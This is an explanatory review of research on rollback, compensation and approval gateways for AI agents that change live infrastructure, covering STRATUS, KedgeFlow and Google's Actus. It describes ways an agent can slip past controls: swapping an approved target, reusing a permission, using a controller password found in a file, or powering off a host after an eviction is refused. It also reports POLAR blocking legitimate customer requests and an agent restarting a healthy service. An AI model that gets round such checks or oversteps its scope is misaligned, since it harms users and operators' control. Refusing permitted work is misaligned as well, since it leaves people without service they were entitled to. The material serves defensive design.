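*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that records every tool call an agent makes. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC tries it again. If that doesn't work, it uses a language model to find another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, RAC reverses all completed actions, starting with the latest, and reports to the agent what it did.

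RAC reverses an action by calling the tool that offsets it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can specify these pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP description. If they don't, a language model chooses them, as it did in most of the tests.

The researchers compared RAC with a standard agent, an agent whose instructions explained how to recover, and SagaLLM, a system in which a language model plans the task and its compensations in advance. They ran each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these three tasks, the instructions did not mention the failures:

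| Task | Standard agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the best test of compensation, because the agent has to undo steps that succeeded. In a repeat with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed all three runs. But on the permanent breakdown, the stronger model raised the standard agent's score from zero to three out of three.

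Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems with confidence. The researchers also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so its scores may not match the original's. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about RAC's result on another task, listing three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

If RAC finds no tool that reverses an action, it assumes that the action had no side effects. This design choice matters more for infrastructure. Perera and colleagues made it because harmless commands, such as printing text, have no reverse. But a command that permanently deletes a disk may also have no reverse, and RAC would skip it during a rollback. In the draft labels by Waghmare and Sufi, more than half of the tools that change something were irreversible, so this could happen often.

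If a compensating action fails, RAC also stops and reports an error, leaving the earlier steps in place. Its rollback covers everything the agent has done, including steps the operator might want to keep.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite risk, that an agent undoes too little. In its example, an agent looks up three people's calendars, proposes times for a meeting and sends invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The software can easily return the agent to the point before the lookup, but people have already received the invitations, and a new lookup may show that the time in them doesn't work.

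DART saves checkpoints during each part of a task. After a failure, it works out which part failed and looks for the latest checkpoint in that part that is safe to restore. A checkpoint is unsafe if a later, completed part has used results that the restore would discard, or if the restore would go back past an outside effect that cannot be rolled back under the rules. If no checkpoint is safe, DART reruns the whole task.

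The researchers tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks, in cases where earlier work had to survive the recovery. DART completed all the cases in their main comparison and repeated a median of one or two steps. Returning to the start of the failed part never worked. Rerunning the whole task always worked, but repeated a median of between 16.5 and 29 steps. In the scheduling tasks, a full rerun took about 35 seconds, compared with about 1 second for DART.

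A simpler method that returned to a fixed earlier point also succeeded in navigation and diagnosis, the two areas where the researchers tried it. It repeated four or five steps, so DART's advantage in those areas was speed. When the researchers tested DART with other language models, its success rate fell to 80 per cent in one navigation case with a GPT model.

In a separate safety check of 47 possible recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and none of the 35 turned out to be unsafe. The researchers wrote the rules for judging safety themselves, and no independent reviewers checked the results. People must also define in advance where each part of a task ends and which effects DART may roll back.

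DART responds only to failures that the software can detect, such as an error message or a timeout. If an agent deletes the wrong disk, the command returns success, so DART does not respond. Its fallback, rerunning the whole task, may also be unsafe for infrastructure. The paper describes this as always safe, but rerunning a task that has already created ten VMs could create ten more. Neither paper reports a test on live infrastructure.

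### When a snapshot limits the damage

The operator, or an execution gateway, should take the snapshot just before the change. Restoring last night's snapshot would also undo the damage, but it would erase a day's work. If the change has several stages, the gateway can take another snapshot before each risky stage, as long as there is enough space and the earlier snapshots are kept.

The snapshot also has to match the scope of the change. If an agent updates a database's software and its data format together, restoring a snapshot of only the data disk could leave new software running on old data. A snapshot of the whole cluster would cover both, but restoring it would also undo any changes other teams had made to the cluster since it was taken. For a change to one service, the operator should save everything that service needs to start, and nothing that other services write to.

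The agent must not be able to delete the snapshot or the backup. Otherwise, the same mistake or stolen credential could destroy both the data and the way to recover it, as happened at PocketOS. Keeping a backup under a separate account protects it from the agent's credentials, and a retention lock, which blocks deletion for a fixed period, can also protect it from an administrator's mistakes. Permission to restore needs limits too, because restoring overwrites current data and, on some systems, deletes newer snapshots.

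Finally, operators have to test a snapshot by restoring it. A message that the snapshot succeeded doesn't prove that the database will start from it, that the encryption key is still available or that the restore will finish in time. Brown and Patterson used the same code for replay and normal operation, so that bugs would show up before an emergency. Most restore procedures aren't used regularly, so operators have to schedule tests. They should run them on an isolated network, because a restored copy of a live shop might otherwise start sending e-mails and charging customers.

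## Can undo ensure that an agent leaves a system no worse than it found it?

Snapshots and compensating actions let an operator undo a change, but somebody still has to notice that the change has failed and decide to reverse it. When an agent repairs a service overnight, nobody may be available to do that. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a system that automates the decision. It lets an agent try a repair on a running cluster, measures whether the cluster has got worse, and reverses the repair if it has. Under this rule, which they call transactional no-regression, the cluster should never end up worse than when the agent started, however many repairs the agent tries.

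STRATUS manages applications on Kubernetes, which runs programs in pods, small groups of containers that start and stop together. It splits the work among four agents. A detection agent looks for failures and a diagnosis agent looks for their causes, and neither may change anything. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses it if necessary. Ordinary code controls which agent runs next.

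### Scoring a broken system

The rule needs a number for how bad things are. In state $s$, let $A$ be the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of service-level violations (broken promises to users, for example about response times) and $L$ the set of unhealthy hosts, which stands for lost capacity. The severity is

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

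If alerts, violations and unhealthy hosts have weights of 1, 2 and 3, a cluster with four alerts, four violations and one unhealthy host scores 4 + 8 + 3 = 15. A repair that cleared three alerts but caused one new violation would lower the score to 14 and count as an improvement. If a violation weighed four times as much as an alert, the same repair would count as making the cluster worse. Under either weighting, the users affected by the new violation are worse off.

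### The commit-or-abort rule

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. **One writer at a time.** While one agent is changing the system, no other agent may change it.
2. **Faithful undo.** The undo agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
3. **A limit on length.** Each attempted repair, called a transaction, contains at most $K$ commands. STRATUS sets $K$ to 20.

STRATUS records the system's state before a transaction. The mitigation agent then runs its commands in order. If the system hasn't crashed and its severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes (a commit). Otherwise, it aborts the transaction and the undo agent restores the recorded state.

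In one of the paper's examples, the agent tries to upgrade a service with a severity of 15. It reduces the service to zero copies, switches it to a new container image (the packaged program) and starts three copies again. But the image is bad. Severity rises to 24 during the transaction and reaches 30 at the end. Because this is above the original 15, the undo agent reverses the commands and severity returns to 15. With the weights above, the increase would correspond to alerts and violations rising from four of each to seven and then nine.

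In the same set of examples, a successful upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so it commits. The rule has to allow the temporary rise because many good repairs begin by taking something offline. Chen and colleagues made up all these scores to illustrate the rule.

The proof is by induction over the states between transactions. Let $b$ be the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure. Severity starts at $b$. After that, an agent may read something, which changes nothing; a transaction may commit, which requires that severity has not risen; or a transaction may abort, which restores the state before it. If severity was at or below $b$ before any of these steps, it is at or below $b$ afterwards. Severity between transactions therefore never exceeds $b$, however many transactions the agent tries.

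The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It also shows only that severity doesn't rise, not that it steadily falls as the paper describes, because a transaction that leaves the score unchanged can commit. An agent could make a series of useless changes and keep them all.

### Making actions reversible

STRATUS approximates faithful undo by allowing only actions that have an undo operation. It rejects destructive commands, such as deleting a namespace (a named section of a cluster) and everything in it, or converts them into recoverable ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

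STRATUS stores the actions on a stack, together with the earlier state of each resource they changed. In the paper's example, the stack holds the deletion of a pod and two patches to one deployment (the object that tells Kubernetes which pods to run). The undo agent starts with the latest entry, because undoing the two patches in the wrong order would leave the first patch in place. The stack covers only the resources that the agent touched, so undoing its actions doesn't roll back the rest of the cluster.

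Before executing a command, the software validates its syntax and, where Kubernetes supports it, performs a dry run and shows the agent the result. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session, because the agent would wait forever for a response. Chen and colleagues report that 10.5 per cent of the commands from STRATUS with GPT-4o would have hung without these restrictions.

They chose the limit of 20 commands by testing how many steps an agent needs. GPT-4o's success rate across all problem types in one benchmark rose from zero with 3 steps to about 54 per cent with 10, and levelled off after 15. This shows that 20 steps are usually enough for the agent, but not that 20 changes in a row are safe for users.

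### One repair that took two attempts

The paper includes a complete log of one repair. In the test, a hotel-booking application lost its storage classes, the definitions Kubernetes uses to create disks. Its databases could not start without disks, and most of the application failed.

On the first attempt, the agent created one of the missing storage classes. A dry run caught an invalid option in its first command, but the corrected command named Amazon's disk service as the provider, although the test cluster used local disks. Kubernetes accepted the command, but no disk appeared. The agent could not fix the mistake by editing the storage class, because Kubernetes does not allow changes to an existing storage class's provider. The undo agent therefore deleted the storage class, and the second attempt started without it.

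The formal rule would probably have allowed the faulty storage class to stay, since it does not seem to have made anything worse. STRATUS removed it because the attempt failed the final health checks. So besides limiting damage, undo can give the next attempt a clean start.

On the second attempt, the agent created all six storage classes with the right provider. Several pods were still crashing when it last checked. STRATUS waited 300 seconds before testing the application again, and all 117 test requests succeeded. If it had waited only 15 seconds, as it did after earlier submissions, it might have undone a correct repair. But if a repair is bad, a longer wait also leaves users with it for longer. The agent had also restarted a healthy service, which was not part of the fix the researchers listed, but this did not affect the verdict.

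### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into small cloud applications and ask an agent to repair them. The main results use a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which is far less capable than current models. These are the results for AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems:

| System, using GPT-4o | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
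|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 223 seconds | $0.21 |
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

The last two rows support the researchers' claim that undo matters. With undo, retries solved seven more problems than a single attempt. Without it, they solved only one more, apparently because each failed repair left changes that got in the way of the next.

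The comparison with AIOpsLab's own agent is weaker evidence. The difference is three problems out of 13, and STRATUS's score of 69.2 per cent is its best across five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random the output is. At the other four settings, STRATUS solved between 33.3 and 56.4 per cent. The researchers set the temperature to zero to make the results more repeatable, but the variation between settings suggests that such a small lead should not be given much weight.

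Cost also varied a lot between problems. Repairing the missing storage classes cost $6.70 in the main results, more than the other twelve problems combined. Chen and colleagues point out that even this is cheap compared with an engineer's time. STRATUS took over three times as long on average as AIOpsLab's agent, and during an outage that delay may matter more than the cost.

On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50 per cent), at an average of 29 minutes and $6.11 each. ITBench's own agent had solved 9.2 per cent, a figure that Chen and colleagues took from the benchmark's paper. But STRATUS solved eight of the nine by restarting the failing pods. The benchmark's faults did not persist after a restart, because the program that injected them did not recognize the new pods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work on real systems, where a wrong setting or a broken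 disk is still there afterwards.

On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems both with and without undo, while a version with no retries solved only 2. The researchers explain that restarts rarely leave anything to clean up, and that the agent could often spot and correct its own mistakes, such as an invented image name, on the next attempt. This explanation seems plausible, but the evidence for undo still comes from just one other benchmark, with 13 problems.

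The experiments show that undo can help an agent finish a repair. However, the published results cover success, time, steps and cost, but not severity scores before and after each run, so they do not test the promise that the agent never leaves the system worse off.

### What happens during a transaction

The proof doesn't cover the states inside a transaction, which Chen and colleagues call hidden because other agents cannot see them, although customers can. In the example with the bad image, every request fails once the agent reduces the service to zero copies, and requests may continue to fail until the undo finishes. The undo restores severity to 15 but doesn't recover the orders that customers gave up on in the meantime.

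The limit of 20 commands shortens this period but does not set a maximum time. If each command took 30 seconds, a transaction could last ten minutes before STRATUS decided whether to keep its changes. The agent can also retry up to nine times. STRATUS spent 22 to 35 minutes on each of the four AIOpsLab problems it failed to solve. Not all of that time was spent making changes, but on a live system, users would have experienced several failed repairs in addition to the original fault.

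STRATUS also compares severity only after the last command. If the second of 20 commands cuts off half the users, the rule as written lets the remaining 18 run. Checking after every command, as NetArena does in the network tests described earlier, would reveal the problem sooner. The limit on severity during the run would have to be above the starting score, because the successful upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. A limit of 23 would allow that upgrade and still stop the bad one at 24, before it had finished.

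### Harm that the score does not count

The severity score counts only alerts, broken service-level promises and unhealthy hosts. So if an agent corrupted a price list or opened a database to the internet without causing any of these, the changes would commit.

STRATUS reduces this risk by checking alerts, test requests and the health of the pods before it accepts a repair. In one test, an application was running the wrong program. All its pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS kept working until they succeeded. The test requests exposed the fault because the wrong program produced errors. Requests that only check whether a page loads would not reveal that its prices are wrong.

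Lost spare capacity is another example. Switching off two of the four hosts described earlier may not raise an alert, in which case the score would stay the same even though one more failure could now cause an outage.

The score also has the opposite problem when the agent's task is to save electricity. A healthy cluster starts with a severity of zero, so if the monitoring software reports a switched-off host as unhealthy, severity rises and STRATUS undoes every attempt to save power by switching hosts off. The operator would have to exclude hosts that are off on purpose and add a measure of spare capacity. The formula was designed for repairing faults, where the cluster is already unhealthy and any reduction in severity is welcome.

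Chen and colleagues argue that undo is still valuable on ITBench, because an agent's changes can have side effects that trigger no alert and do harm later. That is a fair reason to reverse a failed attempt completely, but undo doesn't help after a successful attempt, because STRATUS keeps all of its changes, including any with hidden side effects.

The score can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. The proof assumes that the system stays the same while agents only read from it, but on a live system a second host may fail while the diagnosis agent is reading logs. Severity then exceeds $b$ even though no agent has changed anything. Outside changes also affect the decision to commit. If traffic drops at midnight, a harmful change may appear to have reduced severity, and if traffic surges, STRATUS may undo a repair that was working. Comparing the changed machines with unchanged ones,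 as in a canary deployment, would help to separate the agent's effects from outside ones.

### How faithful is the undo?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice. They mention data held inside applications and effects on outside systems, and say that some operations need compensating actions instead. They also concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

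Their own example of the stack starts with the deletion of a pod, which can't always be undone exactly. Kubernetes can start another pod from the same description, but a user whose shopping basket was only in the old pod's memory has lost it. Under a strict reading of faithful undo, an agent could not run this command or make many ordinary repairs.

The researchers reply that modern cloud systems use desired-state management, so restoring the recorded declaration is often enough. Many applications also come with an operator, a program that contains the knowledge needed to manage the application, and STRATUS could use it to recover. These methods work well for settings but, like reapplying old configuration files, they do not restore lost data or reverse effects outside the system.

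Undo may also be unavailable when it is most needed, because the undo agent sends its commands through the cluster's control plane. If a bad change makes the control plane unreachable, severity is very high and STRATUS should abort, but the undo agent can't reach the cluster to reverse the change. An operator who relies on this method would need another way to reach the cluster, such as out-of-band access to the hosts.

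If a command times out, the agent may not know whether the server carried it out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that retrying without checking can create a duplicate, and that after a restore an agent may compose a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. An undo stack therefore needs an entry for any unanswered command, marked as uncertain until somebody checks what the server did.

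### When other people and programs are changing the system

The first assumption is that there are no concurrent writers. Inside STRATUS, a lock prevents the mitigation agent and the undo agent from changing the system at the same time. STRATUS has no other concurrency control, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

But a live cluster has writers that don't use this lock, including engineers, deployment tools and autoscalers, which adjust the number of copies of a service to match demand. Suppose the agent raises a service from three copies to five, and the autoscaler then raises it to eight because demand has jumped. If STRATUS aborts and restores the recorded three, it erases the autoscaler's change, as in the earlier memory reservation case. Severity may now be higher than it was at the start, even though every part of STRATUS worked as intended. A version condition would make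 Kubernetes refuse the restore, but someone would then have to decide how many copies the service should have.

Other agents may also have acted on the state that the undo removes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an agent returned to an earlier state can conflict with its peers. If one agent empties host 7 and another schedules it to be switched off, undoing the first agent's work moves the VMs back to a host that is about to lose power.

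Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, take a different approach to concurrency. Their system is a general protocol for agents that use tools and read screens, and it is meant for several agents working at once. It combines three mechanisms:

- **A log.** SAFEFLOW records each action or message with an identifier, a time, its source and destination, and whether it is complete. After a failure, the system can see which steps were unfinished.
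- **Locks.** An agent has to acquire a lock before it uses a shared resource. A scheduler decides who goes first, based on how urgent a task is, how long it will probably take and how closely it is connected to other work.
- **A dependency graph.** Each step is a node, and an edge leads from it to every step that needs its result. If a step fails, SAFEFLOW follows the edges and rolls back or replans only the steps that depend on it.

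Suppose an agent plans to move one VM from host 7 to host 3, move another to host 5, and then switch host 7 off. If the first migration fails, the switch-off must not go ahead, because it depends on that migration in the graph. The move to host 5 doesn't depend on it and can stand. STRATUS, by contrast, undoes the whole stack, although Chen and colleagues say they are exploring a version where a language model chooses which actions to reverse.

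SAFEFLOW relies on its graph to record every dependency. If nobody recorded that the switch-off depends on the first migration, SAFEFLOW will not stop the switch-off. STRATUS is not harmed by a missing dependency because it never tries to keep part of a failed attempt. In both systems, the locks bind only the agents that request them, so an engineer typing commands by hand would bypass them.

Li and colleagues built 25 test scenarios in which two to five agents compete for shared resources. SAFEFLOW also assigns trust levels to information, so an agent may read text from an untrusted source but cannot act on it until a separate verifier approves. This addresses prompt injection, which undo can't prevent. But SAFEFLOW has no equivalent of the severity score, so it does not guarantee that a rollback leaves the whole system no worse. An infrastructure operator would probably want to combine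 SAFEFLOW's locks and dependencies with a check like the one in STRATUS.

### Later tests and extensions

*SREGym* (2026) later tested STRATUS with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS had the highest repair rate of the agents tested, 78.5 per cent, which the paper attributes to its ability to undo and retry. With Kimi K2.5, it had the lowest success rates. This suggests that undo is still useful with a stronger model but cannot make up for a weaker one. The evidence is less direct than the AIOpsLab comparison, because STRATUS differs from the competing coding agents in other ways, such as how it prepares monitoring data. It is also not an independent replication, because some of the same researchers worked on both papers.

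Undo is still unusual in research on agents more broadly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store and manage information over long periods, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse outside effects.

One extension moves the examination of the undo path to before the action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, object that in STRATUS people can inspect the rollback only after the agent has acted. Their system looks for a sequence of inverse actions first and gives each one a score $\phi$ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores as high as the confidence of the person who wrote the rule for it. A compensating action loses points according to what it fails to restore, and an irreversible action scores 0. The score of the whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$:

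$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

If the score is below 0.80, or no complete sequence exists, the system refuses the action. For emptying host 7, somebody might score the return migration at 0.90 and switching the host back on at 0.71, because a restart can fail. The plan would take the lowest score, 0.71, rather than the average, so the system would refuse it.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but the stronger models often did worse, probably because the system blocked actions that customers had legitimately asked for. The researchers note that the task score doesn't measure prevented harm, so it is unclear whether the refusals did more good than harm, and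 the same threshold may not suit a data centre. The inverse sequence is also a prediction based on handwritten rules, and it can fail when somebody runs it.

Another extension is to hold changes back until a transaction is complete, so that a failed attempt affects fewer people. *Cordon* (2026) stages an agent's effects this way and reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials on files. This avoids most of the harm inside a transaction, but it depends on the agent working on a private copy, which software can keep for a file but not for a host that the agent drains or powers off.

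Designers also have to decide what to do when an undo step fails. The proof for STRATUS excludes this case. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, records the failure and continues with the remaining steps. This is sensible if the steps are independent, but not if a later step depends on the one that failed. For example, the undo may have to move a VM away before releasing its reserved memory. The framework also keeps its undo records in a buffer of limited size, by default half of the machine's memory. When the buffer is full, it drops the oldest records, which makes those actions permanent. A long series of small changes can cause this before anyone asks for an undo.

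## Who approves a change, and is the approved change the one that runs?

An undo path limits the damage once a change has begun. Before a change begins, a person or a policy has to decide whether to allow it. An execution gateway, which holds the credentials that the agent lacks, then makes sure that the command that runs matches that decision.

### How Google separates proposing from acting

Google divides the work between two systems, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe. AI Operator is an agent that responds first when an alert goes off. It runs several investigations in parallel, looks for the root cause and selects a repair, such as draining traffic from a failing site. It can't carry out the repair itself. Instead it sends a request to Actus, a separate actuation service, which works in five steps:

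1. Actus offers a filtered list of repair tools, and AI Operator asks to use one.
2. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action addresses an open incident, and checks for other actions under way at the same time.
4. It determines whether the plan may run unattended or needs an engineer's approval.
5. It executes the plan and keeps querying the infrastructure to find out whether the action succeeded.

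AI Operator then waits for a set period. If the incident continues, it investigates again and proposes another repair. If it can't find the cause, or the case is outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer, along with its investigation so far.

Actus applies the same checks to requests from agents and people. Before a traffic drain, it verifies that enough capacity is available and enforces a global rate limit on such actions. Such a limit would stop an agent from draining twenty hosts before anyone noticed a problem with the third.

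Google also requires every system that agents act on to support a dry run. Power commands usually don't have one, so an agent under this rule could switch off a host only through a tool that first simulates the effect.

The amount of freedom an agent has depends on its autonomy level:

| Level | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Little beyond raising alerts | Investigate, decide and act |
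| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests a cause | Decide on the change and make it |
| L2, partial | Investigates, plans and executes | Approve each plan before it runs |
| L3, high | Also approves its own actions in specific, well-defined cases | Handle new or complicated incidents |
| L4, full | Manages a whole incident, including second attempts and rollbacks | Set the limits beforehand |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. In the earlier example of emptying a host, L2 would mean the agent prepares the whole plan and an engineer accepts it before the first VM moves.

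When AI Operator requests unattended execution, Actus can still downgrade the request from L3 to L2 at the last moment and send it to an engineer. It does this if it finds a raised risk score or an unusual state in production. The risk assessment considers the time of day, because a site that can be drained safely on a quiet night may be dangerous to drain during the regional peak. It also considers other incidents, deployments in progress and how much of its permitted downtime a service has already used.

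This design is sensible because a fixed list of "safe" actions would miss such differences. But a harmful action still runs unattended if its score doesn't reflect the risk. Downgrades will probably cluster during large outages, when engineers have the least time to read requests.

### What an emergency stop can stop

Actus gives engineers a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission everywhere. Without L3 permission, agents may propose repairs but not execute them unattended.

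Pausing is not always the safest choice. In the upgrade that Chen and colleagues used to illustrate STRATUS, the agent reduces a service to zero copies before starting the new version. If an engineer paused the agent between those two steps, the service would stay down until somebody finished the upgrade or reversed it. An operator therefore needs to see which step each agent has reached and be able to let some sequences finish.

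A stop also can't recall a command that the target has already accepted. For host 7, a stop could cancel a migration still in its pre-copy phase and prevent the later power-off, but it could not restore power if the host had received the power-off command a second earlier.

### What Google measured

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that two tools shortened the average time from the start of an incident to its mitigation. Showing engineers a likely cause written by a language model cut this time by 10 per cent, which Google measured by comparing incidents with and without the help. Dashboards that assemble the relevant evidence cut it by about 44 per cent for the incidents they support. Both are L1 tools, so people still chose and approved every repair. The figures are therefore good evidence that AI helps engineers investigate, but they do not measure whether it can safely act alone.

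The paper states that AI Operator has run across "thousands of incidents" and shows one correct and one wrong diagnosis, but it gives no error rate for unattended actions. Google promotes an agent to L3 only after sustained success against repairs that human experts have verified. A proposal counts as correct only if it matches the exact parameters, such as the program and version to roll back. The paper doesn't publish the scores or the threshold.

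Thousands of runs could support a useful estimate. If $n$ independent unattended actions all went well, the true rate of harmful ones would, with 95 per cent confidence, be below about

$$\frac{3}{n},$$

so 3,000 clean actions would put it under one in a thousand. But the published count covers incidents in which AI Operator ran, including those where an engineer made the decision. Without the number of L3 actions and the number that went wrong, readers can't do this calculation.

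### Three ways an approval can come apart from the command

The Google paper doesn't explain how Actus ties an engineer's approval to the command it later sends. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) focuses on that link and describes three ways it can fail. Its main example is draining a node, which means moving the work off a host so that it can be taken out of service.

- **A swapped target.** An agent has approval to drain a test node. It presents that permission with the name of a production database node.
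- **A permission used twice.** Two tasks present the same permission at the same moment. If two gateways check it without a shared record, both accept it.
- **A retry after a lost reply.** A command takes effect but the reply never arrives, so the agent sends the command again and may duplicate the change.

The first problem can arise without an attacker. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described an agent doing something different from what the developer thought they had approved.

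KedgeFlow is a design for a gateway and the services around it. It assumes the worst about the agent, namely that an attacker controls every request it makes, so all the checks run elsewhere. Suppose the agent wants to drain a node called test-4, whose record is at version 41:

1. The agent submits the exact request, "drain test-4, expected version 41". These values can't change afterwards.
2. An admission controller compares the request with the policy and with evidence from trusted sources, such as monitoring data or a person's review. A tool reply containing "approved=true" doesn't count, because an attacker could have written it.
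3. If the request passes, a separate service issues a signed grant. The grant names the caller, the action, the target, the expected version, the gateway that may use it and its expiry time. It also identifies this particular node, so a later node with the same name won't match.
4. The agent presents the grant to the gateway, which verifies the signature and compares each field with the request. If the agent has replaced test-4 with a database node, the gateway refuses.
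5. The gateway claims the single-use allowance attached to the grant. In one indivisible step, a store shared by all gateways checks that the allowance is unused and marks it as used.
6. The gateway obtains a credential restricted to the target, checks that the policy is still in force and sends the command.
7. The target compares versions. If the node's record has moved on to version 42, it refuses.
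8. The gateway records the outcome. If it can't tell whether the change happened, it records "unknown", and the allowance stays used.

The fifth step prevents an allowance from being used twice. A claim succeeds only if the allowance is unused, and the same step marks it as used. If a grant expires before anyone uses it, a replacement draws on the same allowance and the old grant stops working.

This argument holds only if the store is never restored to an earlier state. If an operator restored it from a snapshot taken before the claim, the allowance would look unused and the agent could drain the node twice. A general restore of the control plane would therefore have to leave these records out. The argument also doesn't cover two allowances issued by mistake for the same job, which the gateway would treat as separate permissions.

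### Why "unknown" has to be an outcome

After a timeout, He and Yu's gateway treats the outcome as "unknown", whereas software tends to assume either failure and retry, or success and carry on. The gateway may query the target for the outcome, but the query never resends the command or restores the allowance. The gateway changes "unknown" to "committed" only if the target's response matches that particular attempt. A drained node is not enough evidence, since another operator might have drained it.

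Power commands show why this caution is worthwhile. Suppose an agent sends a command to switch off host 7, the command times out, and the host is still on a minute later. The command may have been lost, or it may still be queued. If the agent assumes that it failed and moves VMs back to host 7, a command still in the queue could then cut their power. Before reusing the host, the operator needs evidence that the old command can no longer take effect.

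This design can leave some work stuck. If the gateway crashes after claiming the allowance but before sending the command, the allowance is used up although nothing has happened, and the agent needs a new approval. If the shared store is down, no change can go through, not even an urgent repair. An operator would need a separate emergency route for people to use, with its own controls.

The strength of the seventh step depends on the target. He and Yu distinguish three levels. At level A, the target checks the condition and makes the change in one indivisible operation. At level B, the gateway checks just before sending, so the state can still change in between. At level C, software can only observe the result. The Redfish shutdown request shown earlier carries no version condition, so a gateway using it could reach level B at best.

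### What the tests covered

He and Yu tested the single-use allowance by having many clients claim it at once. They created 82 allowances. For 41 of them, 32 clients competed for each allowance, and for the other 41, 128 clients did, for a total of 6,560 attempts. Exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance, and the store refused the other 6,478. The test involved only the store, and the clients sent no commands to any target.

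A second test sent 32 simultaneous calls with the same permission through the whole gateway. One changed the target, and the gateway refused the other 31. In another test, the target made the change but returned an error. The gateway recorded the result as "unknown" and refused the agent's second call, even though it had a new request number. The gateway also rejected requests with a changed target, changed parameters or a forged approval before they used up any allowance.

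These results show that the mechanism works as written in the cases tested, but the test conditions were easy. The three copies of the shared store ran on one computer, and the researchers didn't crash any of them or cut the connections between them. The target was a mock that always checks the version correctly, and scripts played the compromised agent. The design has not yet been shown to work with a real cluster manager or power controller, particularly in recovering from crashes, which the current code does not fully handle.

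A gateway also protects only the routes that pass through it. In the tests, the mock target rejected three attempts to reach it directly. A real data centre has many more routes, including remote logins, old administration scripts and management controllers. If the agent can read a controller's password in a configuration file, it can switch off the host without a grant.

KedgeFlow can ensure that the approved command is the one that runs, but it can't stop a harmful command that the policy approves. In one test, the researchers gave the admission step a deliberately permissive policy and had the agent request a harmful drain. The request received a valid grant, passed every check and took effect.

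### Two sound approvals that conflict

Approvals can also go wrong when each one is reasonable. He and Yu give the example of a service with three healthy nodes that needs two of them. One agent asks to drain the first node, and another asks to drain the second. If $h$ is the number of healthy nodes and $m$ the minimum, each reviewer checks that

$$h - 1 \ge m.$$

With $h = 3$ and $m = 2$, both requests pass. After both drains, one node remains and the service fails.

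None of KedgeFlow's checks prevents this. Each agent drains only the node in its grant and uses its own allowance once. The version conditions match too, because draining the first node doesn't change the record of the second. He and Yu acknowledge that their current protocol doesn't coordinate separate permissions.

Database researchers call this kind of conflict write skew. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a programming case in which one agent deletes a definition because nothing refers to it, while another adds a reference to it. The agents edit different files, so the changes merge without a warning, and the program breaks.

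To prevent the conflict, some component has to check the shared limit at the moment of each change. Kubernetes already does this for the programs it runs. An operator can set a disruption budget that requires, for example, two of a service's three pods to stay available. According to Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node*, if several people then run drain commands in parallel, only one pod goes down at a time. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* explains that the cluster's API server checks each request to evict a pod and returns error 429 if the budget doesn't allow it.

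The budget works only if someone has declared it and the command is checked against it. Direct pod deletion bypasses this check. Out-of-band power control also bypasses it, because the management controller does not track pods. An agent that receives error 429 and switches the host off instead would cause the outage the budget was meant to prevent. The gateway should therefore refuse a power-off until the drain has finished.

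An operator can use reservations for resources without such a budget. In CloudWeaver, which Li and colleagues are building for agents that share a cloud account, an operation must reserve the capacity it will use before the request goes to the cloud provider. With the three-node service, the first drain would reserve the only node the service can spare, and CloudWeaver would delay or refuse the second.

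CloudWeaver locks only the parts of an account that an operation affects. Li and colleagues argue against a single lock for the whole account, though it is simpler, because most operations don't affect each other and would wait for no reason. In CloudWeaver, an agent that creates a VM gets exclusive control of the new VM and places a weaker lock on the network segment above it. Another agent can still create a VM in the same segment, but nobody can delete the segment in the meantime.

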